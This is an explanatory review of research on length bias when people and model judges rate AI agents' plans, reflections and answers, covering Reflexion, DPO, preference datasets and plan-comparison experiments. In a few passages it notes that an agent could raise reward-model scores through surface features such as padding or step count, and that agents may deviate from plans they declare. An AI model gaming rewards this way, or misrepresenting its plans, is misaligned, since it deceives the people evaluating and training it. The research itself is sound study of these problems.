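# Length bias in human judgements of AI agents' plans and reflections

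## What raters judge in an agent's work, and what length bias is

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps, calling tools such as a web browser or a booking system and reading the results. Many agents draft a plan before acting, and after a failed attempt they may write a reflection on what went wrong. Developers ask people to judge these plans and reflections, both to compare agents and to produce training data. When people compare ordinary chatbot answers, they often prefer the longer one. If they also favour longer plans and reflections, training on their judgements could make an agent write more without making it any better at the task.

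"A good plan" can mean one that people prefer when they read it, one that helps the person who follows it, or one that lets an agent complete the task. These meanings are easy to confuse, but a plan can be good in one sense and poor in the others.

### Plans and reflections

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) uses the definition of a plan from classical planning, a sequence of actions that leads from the starting situation to one where the goal holds. Agents' plans are usually looser, written as numbered lists in plain language. An agent may write a plan to keep itself on course during a long job, or for a person who will carry it out or check it before the agent acts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied this kind of checking with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as booking flights between London and Amsterdam. The agent drafted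 a plan, and some participants could add, delete, edit or split its steps. The software then turned each top-level step into a single tool call.

Suppose an airline has cancelled a traveller's flight and an agent must rebook it. Plan A has 4 steps and 200 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word that a language model handles as one unit). The steps are to open the cancelled booking, search for flights on the same route that day, take the earliest one with a free seat at no extra charge, and send the traveller the new confirmation. Plan B has 11 steps and 400 tokens. It has the same four steps plus seven that restate the goal or call for generic checks such as "make sure all details are correct". None of the seven adds a fact, a tool or a decision.

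*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced written reflections that feed an agent's next attempt. An Actor attempts the task and an Evaluator scores the attempt. A Self-Reflection model then reads the score and the trajectory, which is the full record of the attempt, including plans, actions, tool results and any reflections. It writes a short account of the failure and stores it in a memory that holds one to three accounts, which the Actor reads when it tries again. The language model's weights never change. In AlfWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the agent with reflections completed 130 of 134 tasks. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, it solved 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone.

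One of their published examples suggests that an agent may need only a small part of a reflection. The task was to examine a mug under a desk lamp. The agent picked up the mug at desk 1, where the lamp also stood, then went to desk 2 and tried to use a lamp that was not there. Of the five sentences in its reflection, two restate the plan and the task, one gives the mistake as looking for the mug before the lamp, one records that the lamp is on desk 1, and one sets out the next attempt. On that attempt the agent went to desk 1, again took the mug first, switched on the lamp and succeeded. The lamp's location seems to have been the useful part, since the agent succeeded without correcting the order of its search.

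Reflections can also have no effect or do harm. Shinn and colleagues saw no sign of improvement on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and stopped after four attempts. On 50 hard Rust programming problems, reflection without test results lowered the success rate from 60% to 52%, while reflection with test results raised it to 68%. *Honest Lying* (2026) points out that the method assumes the written diagnosis correctly identifies the cause of failure. A false diagnosis stays in memory, and the agent acts on it again in later attempts.

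A critique, a related kind of text, is a written list of problems that a person or a model finds in a piece of work. *Counsel* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, to mean the explanation that a model judge (a language model acting as a rater) gives for its verdict.

### How people judge them

Raters most often judge by choosing between two texts. Balepur and colleagues showed each participant a maths or trivia question with two plans in random order, and asked them to pick the plan that would help them answer more accurately and quickly, or call it a tie. They collected 5,584 comparisons from 126 people on 300 questions. Each comparison with a winner gives a preference pair, which is two outputs for the same task, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

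In other studies, people judge every step. For *Deep Research Comparator* (2025), 17 annotators gave 1,281 up or down votes to single steps of agents that search the web and write reports. Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) asked a different question in *BrowserArena*, where people marked each step of a web-browsing agent as correct or incorrect against the goal the agent had stated for it, and explained what fell short. *Annotrace* (2026), which presents a tool for such work, notes that researchers often build their own schemes, so step scores from different studies are hard to compare.

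Raters can also compare whole trajectories. In *BrowserArena*, users submitted a task, looked at the records of two agents attempting it, with an animation of the browser, and then voted. The researchers ranked five models from 109 such comparisons, then showed 25 of them to new raters. The new majority matched the original vote in 63.2% of cases, and in all cases once ties were excluded, so people mostly agreed on which agent did better but not on when to call a tie. The new raters took 57 seconds on average to choose, which is not long to check whether each step in two runs matched its description.

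Agents can rank differently when people judge their individual steps instead of their finished reports. Among the three agents in *Deep Research Comparator*, GPT Researcher ranked first on its finished reports, yet only 74.66% of the votes on its steps were upvotes, against about 90% for each of the other two. The researchers attribute this to its step messages, which were often abstract or minimal, whereas an agent that displayed its reasoning and actions in detail did better. The three agents differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot isolate an effect of length, but the gap is what one would expect if people who vote on steps are partly grading how much each step shows them.

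### From choices to a training signal

To turn choices into scores, most of this research uses the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives every item a score and makes the chance that A beats B depend on the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that a rater chooses A over B, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A leads by one point, and 88% if A leads by two. A reward model learns such scores from preference pairs so that it can predict which output a rater would choose. Developers can then train an agent to produce text that scores highly.

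Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. Their method, DPO for short, trains the language model on the pairs directly. It computes a score $s$ for each text and, from the two scores in a preference pair, a loss for that pair:

$$s(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)$$

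The task or prompt is $x$, the chosen text is $y_w$ (w for "win") and the rejected text is $y_l$ (l for "lose"). Training minimises the average of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$ over all preference pairs. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, assigns to text $y$ given the task. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this training began. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises drift from the reference model. $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $\sigma$ is again the logistic function.

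The score $s$ replaces $r$ in the Bradley–Terry model. At the start the two models are identical, so both scores are zero and the implied chance of picking the chosen text is 50%. Training then raises the probability of the chosen text relative to the rejected one, with the largest updates on pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly.

The loss does not record why a rater chose one plan over another. If raters pick Plan B, training favours all of Plan B, including its seven empty steps, which is one way that DPO can make an agent's writing longer. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for whole trajectories, where every action receives the same credit whatever it contributed. The chosen and rejected trajectories also seldom have the same number of steps. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan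 and colleagues, 2024) shows that, when the lengths differ, extending the DPO derivation to many steps leaves a term that depends on length and does not cancel.

### What counts as length bias

Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a preference for longer text beyond what its extra content justifies. If Plan B had included a step to check that the new connection leaves time for passport control, raters would have had a good reason to choose it regardless of its length.

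In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) count a reward model as length-biased if an answer's length changes its reward when correctness stays fixed. For school maths problems, they generated a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words) and a padded correct answer (477 words). An unbiased model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or padded. All five models they tested failed. An older one rewarded padding, while several newer ones penalised it so heavily that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

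The Bradley–Terry formula can express this with one more term. Write $q$ for what a plan is worth to the rater, $\ell$ for its length in tokens, and $\lambda$ for the weight that length carries on its own account:

$$P(B \succ A) = \sigma\big( (q_B - q_A) + \lambda(\ell_B - \ell_A) \big)$$

Length bias means that $\lambda$ is not zero. Suppose the two flight plans are worth the same and 60% of raters choose B, which has 200 surplus tokens. Then $200\lambda = \ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, so $\lambda$ is about 0.002 per token, and raters would choose a plan with 400 surplus tokens 69% of the time. These figures are illustrative, and real raters surely lose patience at some point, which a linear model cannot capture. Padding also takes time to read, so a sensible rater with no bias might choose B less than half the time, and 50% is therefore not quite the right benchmark.

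A plan's length can be measured by its total tokens, its number of steps or the length of each step. Plan B has twice the tokens of Plan A and nearly three times the steps, but its steps are shorter, at about 36 tokens each against 50. A rater who likes many steps and a rater who likes short steps would both pick Plan B, for unrelated reasons. Balepur and colleagues, whose participants tended to prefer shorter plans, therefore measured step count and words per step separately. Elaborateness is also distinct from length, because restatement, generic checks and headings can make a plan look more thorough at the same token count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats length in characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type as four separate biases in reward models.

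Useful extra content is hard to tell from padding. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) sets a minimal sufficient answer for each prompt and counts only the characters beyond it, which suits questions with a brief, settled answer. That baseline is less clear for reflections. For example, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a safeguard that requires an agent to cite specific past episodes for each reflection. The citations add length but make a baseless lesson less likely. The baseline is even less clear for plans, because nobody knows what is sufficient until the plan has been carried out.

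### What the text cannot settle

Plan B is 200 tokens longer than Plan A and gives a reader no more information, but the extra text might help an agent that acts on the plan. "Make sure all details are correct" could prompt the agent to reopen the booking and catch a wrong date. The same line could also use up the agent's allowance of steps or lead it to submit a form twice. The outcome depends on the model, the airline's website and the software between them. In He and colleagues' system, a plan can fail because it is too compact. Each top-level step becomes one action, so when a step combines two actions, one can be lost. Other agents may not follow the plan at all. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) starts from the observation that an agent can declare a plan and then deviate from it during execution.

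People who judge plans by reading them can miss problems that appear when the plans are used. Balepur and colleagues examined 129 cases in which most participants preferred the less helpful plan. In one, the preferred plan had users find a sport's country of origin with a single search, which led one of them to an irrelevant page. The rejected plan split the search in two, and everyone who used it got the answer. In another case, every participant rejected a correct plan that ended with a redundant instruction to round the answer, and chose a tidy-looking plan that gave the wrong result because of an error that wasn't visible in its text. The researchers also examined 100 failed attempts by people and an agent using unhelpful plans, and found that most failures came from carrying out a correct step badly.

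Reflections pose the same problem. *BenchTrace* (2026) tests whether a reflection detects a failure, locates the step and diagnoses the cause. Reflections that got all three right significantly improved the agent's chance of avoiding the failure later, while getting only the location right was associated with worse avoidance. A rater who reads only the reflection cannot check the location or the cause, however carefully the agent has explained them.

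The most direct way to compare plans is to run them. To build its preference pairs, *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) inserts each candidate plan into the agent's prompt, has the agent attempt the task several times, and averages the reward. For the cancelled flight, one would run Plans A and B repeatedly in a simulated booking system and count the correct rebookings. The count would measure task success for that particular agent, but not which plan the traveller would rather read.

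## Preference datasets: how often the longer text wins

Most of the human judgements that researchers have examined for effects of length concern ordinary chatbot answers and summaries, and many date from before 2025. In these data, the longer text tends to win more often, though the difference is usually modest and varies with the kind of request. Some of this preference is justified, because longer texts often contain more information.

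### Length gaps between chosen and rejected texts

Much of the work on length has used two older datasets. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data (HH) contain conversations with an assistant, ranked by people. The Reddit TL;DR data contain short summaries of Reddit posts, judged by people for quality. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) measured the lengths of the chosen and rejected texts in both. A more recent analysis, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), found a still smaller gap in length between chosen and rejected texts.

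| Data | Mean length, chosen / rejected | Median, chosen / rejected | Gap in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH dialogues (Park and colleagues) | 79.6 / 75.7 tokens | 57 / 51 | 5% |
| TL;DR summaries (Park and colleagues) | 37.9 / 35.2 tokens | 36 / 34 | 8% |
| Answers in *Preference learning in shades of gray* | 956 / 940 characters | 739 / 716 | 2% |

These gaps are small compared with the variation in length. The standard deviation is about 74 tokens in HH and 14 in TL;DR, so the chosen texts are longer by roughly 0.05 and 0.2 standard deviations, respectively.

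A gap in average length doesn't measure how often the longer text wins. If the two texts in every pair differed by $d$ tokens and the longer one won a share $p$ of the time, the gap in means would be $(2p-1)d$. The HH gap of 3.9 tokens would then mean that the longer answer wins about 60% of the time if $d$ is 20, or 55% if $d$ is 40. Real pairs differ by varying amounts, but the arithmetic shows that longer answers can win noticeably more than half the time even when the average gap is only four tokens. Small gaps can also have large effects. Models that Park and colleagues trained on these data wrote answers about twice as long.

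Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, plotted the lengths of answers in 14 widely used preference datasets and found that the chosen answers were generally longer. They took this as a sign of length bias in human labelling, but this is more than the survey can support, because only some of the datasets record human choices and the 14 are not all independent. Those with many human choices include 385,000 preferences from Reddit and 19,578 comparisons from WebGPT, an early project on long-form question answering. Among the others, one replaces the favoured answers in Anthropic's data with text from GPT-4, another has labels from a reward model, and a third is a corpus of human and ChatGPT answers built for comparing the two. Two more are versions of a single collection, UltraFeedback.

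### People compared with model judges

A more direct measure is how often the longer text wins at each difference in length. In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) plotted this for 21,690 comparisons of answers in ten Indian languages. The questions covered health, finance and local culture. Three native speakers judged each pair on a smartphone, and the majority decided the result. GPT-4 judged the same pairs.

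People and GPT-4 both slightly favoured the longer answer. This preference grew with the difference in length up to about 100 words, then weakened. When the difference was between 40 and 100 words, GPT-4 chose the longer answer about 60% of the time, and people were slightly more biased. Watts and colleagues had limited answers to 300 words, and they suspect that very long ones contained gibberish, since many of the models were weak in the languages tested.

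If each extra word had a constant weight, as in the earlier formula, an answer that wins 60% of the time with 40 extra words should win 73% of the time with 100. Instead, the rate at which GPT-4 chose the longer answer stayed flat within that range. Its choices there seem to have depended more on which answer was longer than on how much longer it was.

An earlier experiment points the other way on people and models. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to judge pairs of conversations from HH and compared its verdicts with the human labels. When people had chosen the longer answer, GPT-4 mostly agreed. When they had chosen the shorter one, it agreed much less often. Saito and colleagues turned the difference into a score:

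$$\text{bias} = P(\text{disagree} \mid \text{person chose shorter}) - P(\text{disagree} \mid \text{person chose longer})$$

GPT-4 scored 0.328 and the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.428, where zero would mean that agreement did not depend on length.

The score can be positive even when the model and people favour length equally. Suppose each picks the longer answer in 60% of pairs, independently and at random. The model then disagrees with 60% of people's short choices and 40% of their long ones, which gives a score of 0.2. GPT-4's score was higher. If people chose the longer answer 60% of the time, GPT-4 could have that score and favour length equally only if it disagreed with about two thirds of their long choices. But Saito and colleagues found high agreement on those, so GPT-4 probably favoured length more than people did on these conversations.

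The two results need not conflict, since the languages, tasks, raters and measures all differ. In a third comparison, Hu and colleagues had 25 people who work on language models in industry or research compare GPT-4's answers with a fixed set of reference answers, also by GPT-4. When GPT-4 was instructed to be concise, its answers won 10.8% of the time with people and 16.0% with GPT-4 as judge. When it was instructed to be detailed, they won 61.6% and 65.8%. The gap between the concise and detailed win rates is about 50 percentage points for both kinds of rater. These results don't support a general rule that models favour length more than people do, or the reverse. GPT-4 is also an old judge by now, and several of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalised padding.

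### When a longer text wins because it says more

A longer answer might win for reasons other than its length. Watts and colleagues noticed that their raters liked answers with good formatting, colloquial language and examples. Examples add words, so a rater who wanted them would often pick the longer answer without caring about its length.

Hu and colleagues tried to separate the two. They define the win rate as the share of requests on which a rater gives one model's answer a higher quality than the other's, and they split quality into two parts:

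$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $z$ the answer and $e$ the rater. $D$ is desirability, the chance that the rater will accept the answer. It depends on things like correctness, consistency and tone, and is meant to be independent of length. $H$ is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, measured as conditional entropy. It grows with length.

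The researchers tested desirability by altering GPT-4's answers while keeping information mass roughly constant. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred an original answer to the same answer pasted three times, which was longer but added no information. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost, as did biased, illogical and toxic ones. To test information mass, the researchers asked for concise, ordinary and detailed answers. The win rate rose in that order, but only up to a point. Against ordinary answers averaging 364 words, answers of about 146 words won 21% of the time, those of about 708 words won 71%, and those of about 913 words won 67%.

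The repetition test is good evidence that length alone does not make this judge prefer a text. But the split between desirability and information mass is not clean. New material raises entropy whether or not it is useful to the reader, so the seven empty steps of Plan B, for example, would probably add to its information mass. Hu and colleagues also attribute the drop at 900 words to a loss of desirability, which means that in practice desirability depends on length too.

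People then compared answers of similar length, with reference answers drawn from the same word range. The detailed answers' win rate fell from 61.6% to 56.0%, which removes about half of their lead over an even split. The concise answers' win rate rose from 10.8% to 29.6%, which suggests a large effect of length, but weaker models did not show the same rise. Concise answers from Llama 3 70B went from 5.7% to 7.2%, and those from Qwen1.5 72B slipped from 9.2% to 8.6%. For those two models, being short was evidently not the main reason the concise answers lost.

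Hu and colleagues use these human figures to criticise the length-controlled win rate, a statistical estimate of how often an answer would win if both were equally long. The estimate for GPT-4's concise answers was 35.2%, whereas people chose them only 10.8% of the time. But people were choosing between answers of unequal length, so the fairer comparison is with the human win rate at matched length, 29.6%, which is only about six points below the estimate.

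Hu and colleagues ran an early test of how much of the gain from preference training remains when lengths are matched. They compared three sizes of the TÜLU 2 model before and after DPO, with GPT-4 as judge. DPO made the answers 39% to 45% longer. When the reference answers matched in length, 68% to 84% of the gain in win rate remained, and the smallest model lost the most.

In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers made 1,530 comparisons of legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written to three levels of quality. The lawyers picked the better document 66.9% of the time, but it was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs, so the choices alone cannot separate the effect of quality from that of length. The size of the gap in length made little difference. Lawyers picked the better document 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps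 and 65.7% of the time in the quarter with the largest.

Yang and colleagues therefore reversed the lengths. They kept each excellent document, generated a new version of the weaker one that was longer than it, and asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. A simple model treats length as adding $L$ to the win rate before the reversal and subtracting the same amount after it, with $Q$ for everything else:

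$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

This gives $L = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$, so length is associated with about two thirds of the original advantage. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of about 44% to 94%. Yang and colleagues point out that this share is not a measure of bias. They had the model write a longer document instead of padding the weaker one with empty words, and the longer document may well have covered more of the law.

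Extra length seems to have added less value in medicine. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) examined pairwise preferences between answers to clinical cases and found that the winning answers were systematically longer, but that preference scores were negatively associated with the safety parts of the scoring rubric.

### How the request changes the wanted length

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that no single adjustment for length can be right, because people want long answers to some requests and short ones to others. They call the first kind of request length-sensitive and the second length-neutral. For example, someone who asks for an explanation suited to a five-year-old usually wants detail, while someone who asks what gives garlic its spice wants only the answer.

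In their results on the WebGPT comparisons, an ordinary reward model disagreed with people on 64% of the length-neutral pairs and 19% of the length-sensitive ones. Two existing methods for removing the influence of length cut disagreement on the length-neutral pairs to 37% and 39%, but raised it on the length-sensitive pairs to 44% and 45%. Overall accuracy dropped from 62.2% to 59.1% and 57.9%, because length had helped to predict what people chose.

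That does not settle whether people were right to choose as they did, and the labels make the question harder. Bu and colleagues labelled a pair length-neutral if the person had chosen the shorter answer and length-sensitive otherwise, rather than reading the requests to sort them. A request for a long explanation therefore counts as length-neutral if the person chose the shorter answer because the longer one contained an error. A careless preference for padding counts as a sign that the request called for length. The figures show that reward models fail when people choose the shorter answer, which is too narrow a finding to support the argument.

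Bu and colleagues correlated human ratings with answer length on four Reddit forums, covering academia, cooking, baking and law, and found that the strength of the link varied by forum. It probably varies by task for plans too. Moving a company's data to a new system needs a much longer plan than rebooking one flight, so a rater who prefers the longer plan only for the data move is not biased.

### Human judgements of agents' steps and tool use

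Researchers have also collected many human labels of agents' work, but rarely to study length, and their collection methods often make length hard to examine.

In *RideWay* (2026), people compare two records of an agent successfully completing the same task and say which was more efficient. The instructions define efficiency as the absence of avoidable detours, such as repeated tool calls or needless conversation, and encourage ties. Raters see the full transcripts without any counts of calls or turns. This is close to the reverse of a test for length bias, since raters are told to penalise wasted steps. It shows that a developer can ask people to judge efficiency directly, but not which record they would favour without those instructions.

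*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) describes preference pairs of whole trajectories. A panel of three model judges scored each trajectory, and two people checked a sample of the pairs. The researchers balanced the pairs by length and by the share of text devoted to tools, so that a reward model could not succeed by counting words. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it removes the pattern needed to study length bias.

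For *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three people labelled each of 2,264 actions by agents operating a computer, marking whether the action served the user's task. Another annotator had already removed uninformative steps, such as waiting or clicking on an empty part of the screen. These steps pad a trajectory, so the labels do not show whether people would have objected to the padding.

*Counsel* does report length. Its annotators rated model judges' verdicts on agents' runs, and the researchers checked whether one model's agents wrote more than another's. Qwen3's agents produced about a third of a standard deviation more tokens per step. The researchers called this difference small and concluded that length bias was not a concern. That inference is weak, because the gap is larger, in standard deviations, than those between chosen and rejected texts in HH and TL;DR. Comparing two models'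 average lengths also doesn't test for bias. A test would need to relate each step's length to the verdict on it.

For the dataset in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025), people saw an agent's conversation at different points in time and judged whether it should answer at once or call a tool again for fresh information. The researchers kept the 3,016 of 5,592 cases in which annotators clearly favoured one option. The extra call makes the trajectory longer, and its value depends on how stale the earlier result is. For example, it makes sense to check seat availability again after a day, but not after ten seconds.

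None of these datasets shows how often people choose the longer plan, step or trajectory. The closest evidence is in *Deep Research Comparator*, where terse step messages received a lower share of upvotes, but this comparison cannot isolate the effect of length. Most of the evidence on length so far comes from judgements of ordinary answers.

### What such data cannot show about plans

Suppose a developer did have thousands of human choices between plans, with their lengths. The choices alone would still not reveal a bias. Say that each extra token adds $\gamma$ to what a plan is really worth to the rater, with $\lambda$ as before for the weight of length itself. For a pair whose lengths differ by $\Delta\ell$ tokens, the chance that the longer plan wins is

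$$P = \sigma\big((\gamma + \lambda)\,\Delta\ell\big)$$

The data determine only the sum $\gamma + \lambda$. The 60% vote for Plan B in the earlier example puts the sum at about 0.002. That could be pure bias, with $\gamma = 0$, or equally raters responding correctly to useful content, with $\lambda = 0$. It could even come from raters who dislike length, with $\gamma = 0.003$ and $\lambda = -0.001$. More choices would give a more precise estimate of the sum but leave the split as uncertain as before.

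Controlling for quality would help, but the quality of a plan is hard to measure. With factual questions, a researcher can at least compare pairs in which both answers are correct. Two plans that both lead to a correct rebooking may still differ in how easily they go wrong, which is hard to judge from reading them. The models that write longer plans may also be more capable, in which case longer plans would succeed more often for reasons unrelated to the extra text.

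There is also little reason to assume that the preference for longer answers applies equally to plans. An extra step in a plan makes work for whoever follows it, whereas extra words in an answer only take time to read. People choosing a plan for their own use may anticipate that work and favour a shorter plan. Raters who will never carry out the plan don't have that reason to favour a shorter one, so even whether people prefer longer or shorter plans could depend on who is asked and what happens after they choose.

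## Experiments with people choosing between plans

The most direct evidence on how people choose between plans comes from Planorama, a web interface that Balepur and colleagues built to compare the plans people prefer with the plans that help them. Besides the comparisons described earlier, they recorded 4,388 executions, in each of which a person used one of the study's 600 plans to answer a question. People tended to prefer plans with fewer steps, the opposite of what we would expect from the data on chatbot answers. Their choices also poorly predicted which plan would help.

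### How Planorama measured helpfulness

Half of the questions were maths word problems, and half were trivia questions that need several facts, such as who built the castle named after the city where the author of *Species Plantarum* studied. Balepur and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly without a plan. Four language models then wrote the plans, and the same model wrote both plans for a question. The researchers told the models to use as few steps as possible, between 2 and 10, and to word them briefly. The plans averaged about three steps.

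After participants chose between the two plans for a question, the software assigned them one at random and displayed its steps one at a time. They had 180 seconds to find the answer, with a calculator for maths questions or a web search for trivia. They earned coursework credit or a dollar per question, and the 12 best in accuracy and speed won another $50 each. A third of the participants skipped the comparison and did about as well as the rest, so choosing beforehand seems to have had little effect on performance.

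A plan's average result depends partly on who happened to use it, since a skilled person may succeed with a bad plan. To allow for this, the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of test items together. In simplified form, their model is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(k_i(a_j - b_i)\big), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\log t] = m + k_i(b_i - a_j)$$

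Here $a_j$ is the skill of person $j$, and $b_i$ is the difficulty of answering the question with plan $i$. The number $k_i$ sets how sharply results depend on skill, $t$ is the time taken, $m$ is a baseline, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function as before. The full model rescales $b_i$ and $k_i$ separately for accuracy and time, and uses times only from correct answers. Two plans for the same question share the question's own difficulty, so the plan with the lower $b_i$ is more helpful.

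### Preferred plans and helpful plans

The plan that most people preferred was also the more helpful one for 52.0% of the maths questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions, counting ties as half. Chance would give 50%. With 150 questions of each kind, the sampling error is about eight points either way, so the results are consistent with people having either no ability or a modest ability to spot the better plan.

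These results probably understate any ability people have to pick the more helpful plan, because the label "more helpful" is uncertain. On average, only eight or nine people used each plan. Suppose people answer correctly 80% of the time with one plan and 70% of the time with the other. If eight people try each, the better plan will have the higher accuracy only about two times in three. With labels that unreliable, people who actually picked the better plan 65% of the time would appear to do so only 55% of the time. The real labels also reflect speed, which adds some information, so they may be more reliable than this.

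Another analysis in the study does not depend on those labels. The software assigned plans at random, so some people got the plan they had picked and others got the one they had rejected. If people could tell which plan suited them, those who got their pick should have done better. Balepur and colleagues found hardly any difference in accuracy or speed. This is stronger evidence than the agreement rates because it pools results over many questions. It also counts against the idea that individuals know which plan works for them and only the majority vote is wrong.

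Models did little better at predicting which plans would help people. GPT-4o picked the more helpful plan for 58.7% of the maths questions and 56.3% of the trivia questions. The six reward models tested scored between 51% and 60%, and an agent's own success with the plans predicted helpfulness about as poorly. The reward models matched people's preferences more often, 53% to 67% of the time, as one would expect of models trained mostly on preferences.

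### The preference for fewer steps

To find out what drove the choices, Balepur and colleagues measured five features of each plan: number of steps, words per step, overlap with the question's wording, variety of vocabulary and ease of reading. They then used the differences between the two plans to predict which one people preferred, which one helped people and which one models (GPT-4o and the reward models combined) preferred.

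| Outcome | Weight per extra step, maths | Weight per extra step, trivia | Variation explained by all five features, maths / trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's preference | −0.12 | −0.08 | 12% / 14% |
| Helpfulness to people | −0.01 (not significant) | −0.20 | none / 5% |
| Models' preference | +0.01 (not significant) | +0.17 | 37% / 58% |

People's preference is measured as the gap between the two plans' shares of the votes, so a weight of −0.12 means that an extra step shifts an even split to roughly 44% for the plan with that step and 56% for the other. Helpfulness has a different scale, so the −0.20 for trivia does not mean that steps mattered more for helpfulness than for preference. People also preferred fewer words per step in both subjects.

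Balepur and colleagues call people's preference for plans with fewer steps an inverse verbosity bias. The name fits the maths results, where the number of steps had no detectable effect on how well people did. It fits the trivia results less well, because fewer steps did help people there and the preference was at least partly justified. The models' preference for trivia plans with more steps looks much more like length bias in the usual sense, because fewer steps helped both people and the agent. Simple features also explained more than half of the variation in the models' preferences for trivia plans, so a model could raise its score considerably by changing how a plan looks.

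These results cover only short plans. The typical plan had about three steps, so people mostly chose between two, three and four steps, and a fourth step may well add something. None of the plans resembled Plan B from the flight example, which has seven steps that add nothing. People who dislike a fourth step would presumably dislike an eleventh too, but they might instead take a long plan as a sign of care, and the results don't show which.

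The preference for shorter plans sometimes misled people. In the earlier question about the country of origin of the sport that the Auckland Aces play, the popular single search took one user to a page about the Super Smash, a cricket competition. This shows how a shorter plan can hide a difficult step, though the failure depended on one person's search and might not happen again with another search engine.

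In other cases length had nothing to do with the mistake. A question about Andrew Stanton's notable works had two nearly identical plans, one asking for the director's "major films" and the other for the "biggest box office hit". People preferred the second wording, perhaps because it was more vivid. Five of them searched for that phrase and reached the page for *John Carter*. Accuracy was 67% with that plan and 100% with the other. In a basketball problem, most people preferred the plan that totalled the points over 15 games before dividing. The other plan used points per game throughout, which kept the numbers small. Accuracy was 30% with the popular plan and 100% with the other. People seem to have judged these plans by appeal or familiarity, so removing the effect of length would not have corrected their choices.

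Longer plans may also suit some people better than others. In maths, the plans whose results depended most on the user's skill tended to be longer. In one question, people had to find which of two sisters had bought more beads, and by how many. The three-step plan was to work out each sister's total and subtract. The five-step plan went through the packs colour by colour, and success with it depended more on skill. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the extra steps slow people down. The examples they print are the most extreme ones, so they don't show how common the effect is.

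### What people cut from an agent's plan

He and colleagues let people change a plan instead of choosing between two. An agent would then carry out the plan, so participants had to read it but not follow it. Of the 121 who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. They deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split a step in two 126 times. Splitting also adds a step, so 309 edits made plans longer, and the overall tilt towards shorter plans was only mild. A single deletion could remove several sub-steps, though, so the counts may understate how much text people cut. One participant complained that the plans were "far, far too detailed" and saw no need to read everything the agent was going to do.

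On average, editing made the plans worse, lowering their mean score on the researchers' 1-to-5 scale from 3.8 to about 3.65. For the three tasks that began with a flawless plan, the mean fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. In one of these, a task about setting and changing alarms, the share of correct results fell from around 90% to just under 80%. Editing helped where the original plan had combined two currency transactions in one step, because some people noticed and split it. He and colleagues do not report how much of the harm came from deletions and how much from other edits, so their results cannot show that shortening the plans caused it.

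Anyone who shortens a plan, or picks the shorter of two, needs to notice when something essential is missing. People seem to be poor at this. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one explanation each of an AI's moral judgement about a picture and a short scenario. People reported an error in 69% of the explanations with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those missing a necessary step. They also reported errors in 16% of the sound explanations, so some of the 39% were probably lucky guesses. The study did not test plans, but the problem should carry over, because a reader has to know what belongs in a plan to notice that it is missing. For example, a reader could miss that a short rebooking plan never sends the traveller a new confirmation.

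### Formats that put the plan on display

Preferences for plans may depend on how organised they look as well as on their length. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of presenting a model's solution to a problem. Plan-and-Solve states a plan and then carries it out, Least-to-Most breaks the problem into smaller questions, and plain step-by-step reasoning works towards the answer without setting out a structure first. The other formats included a bare answer and a solution built on a reusable template.

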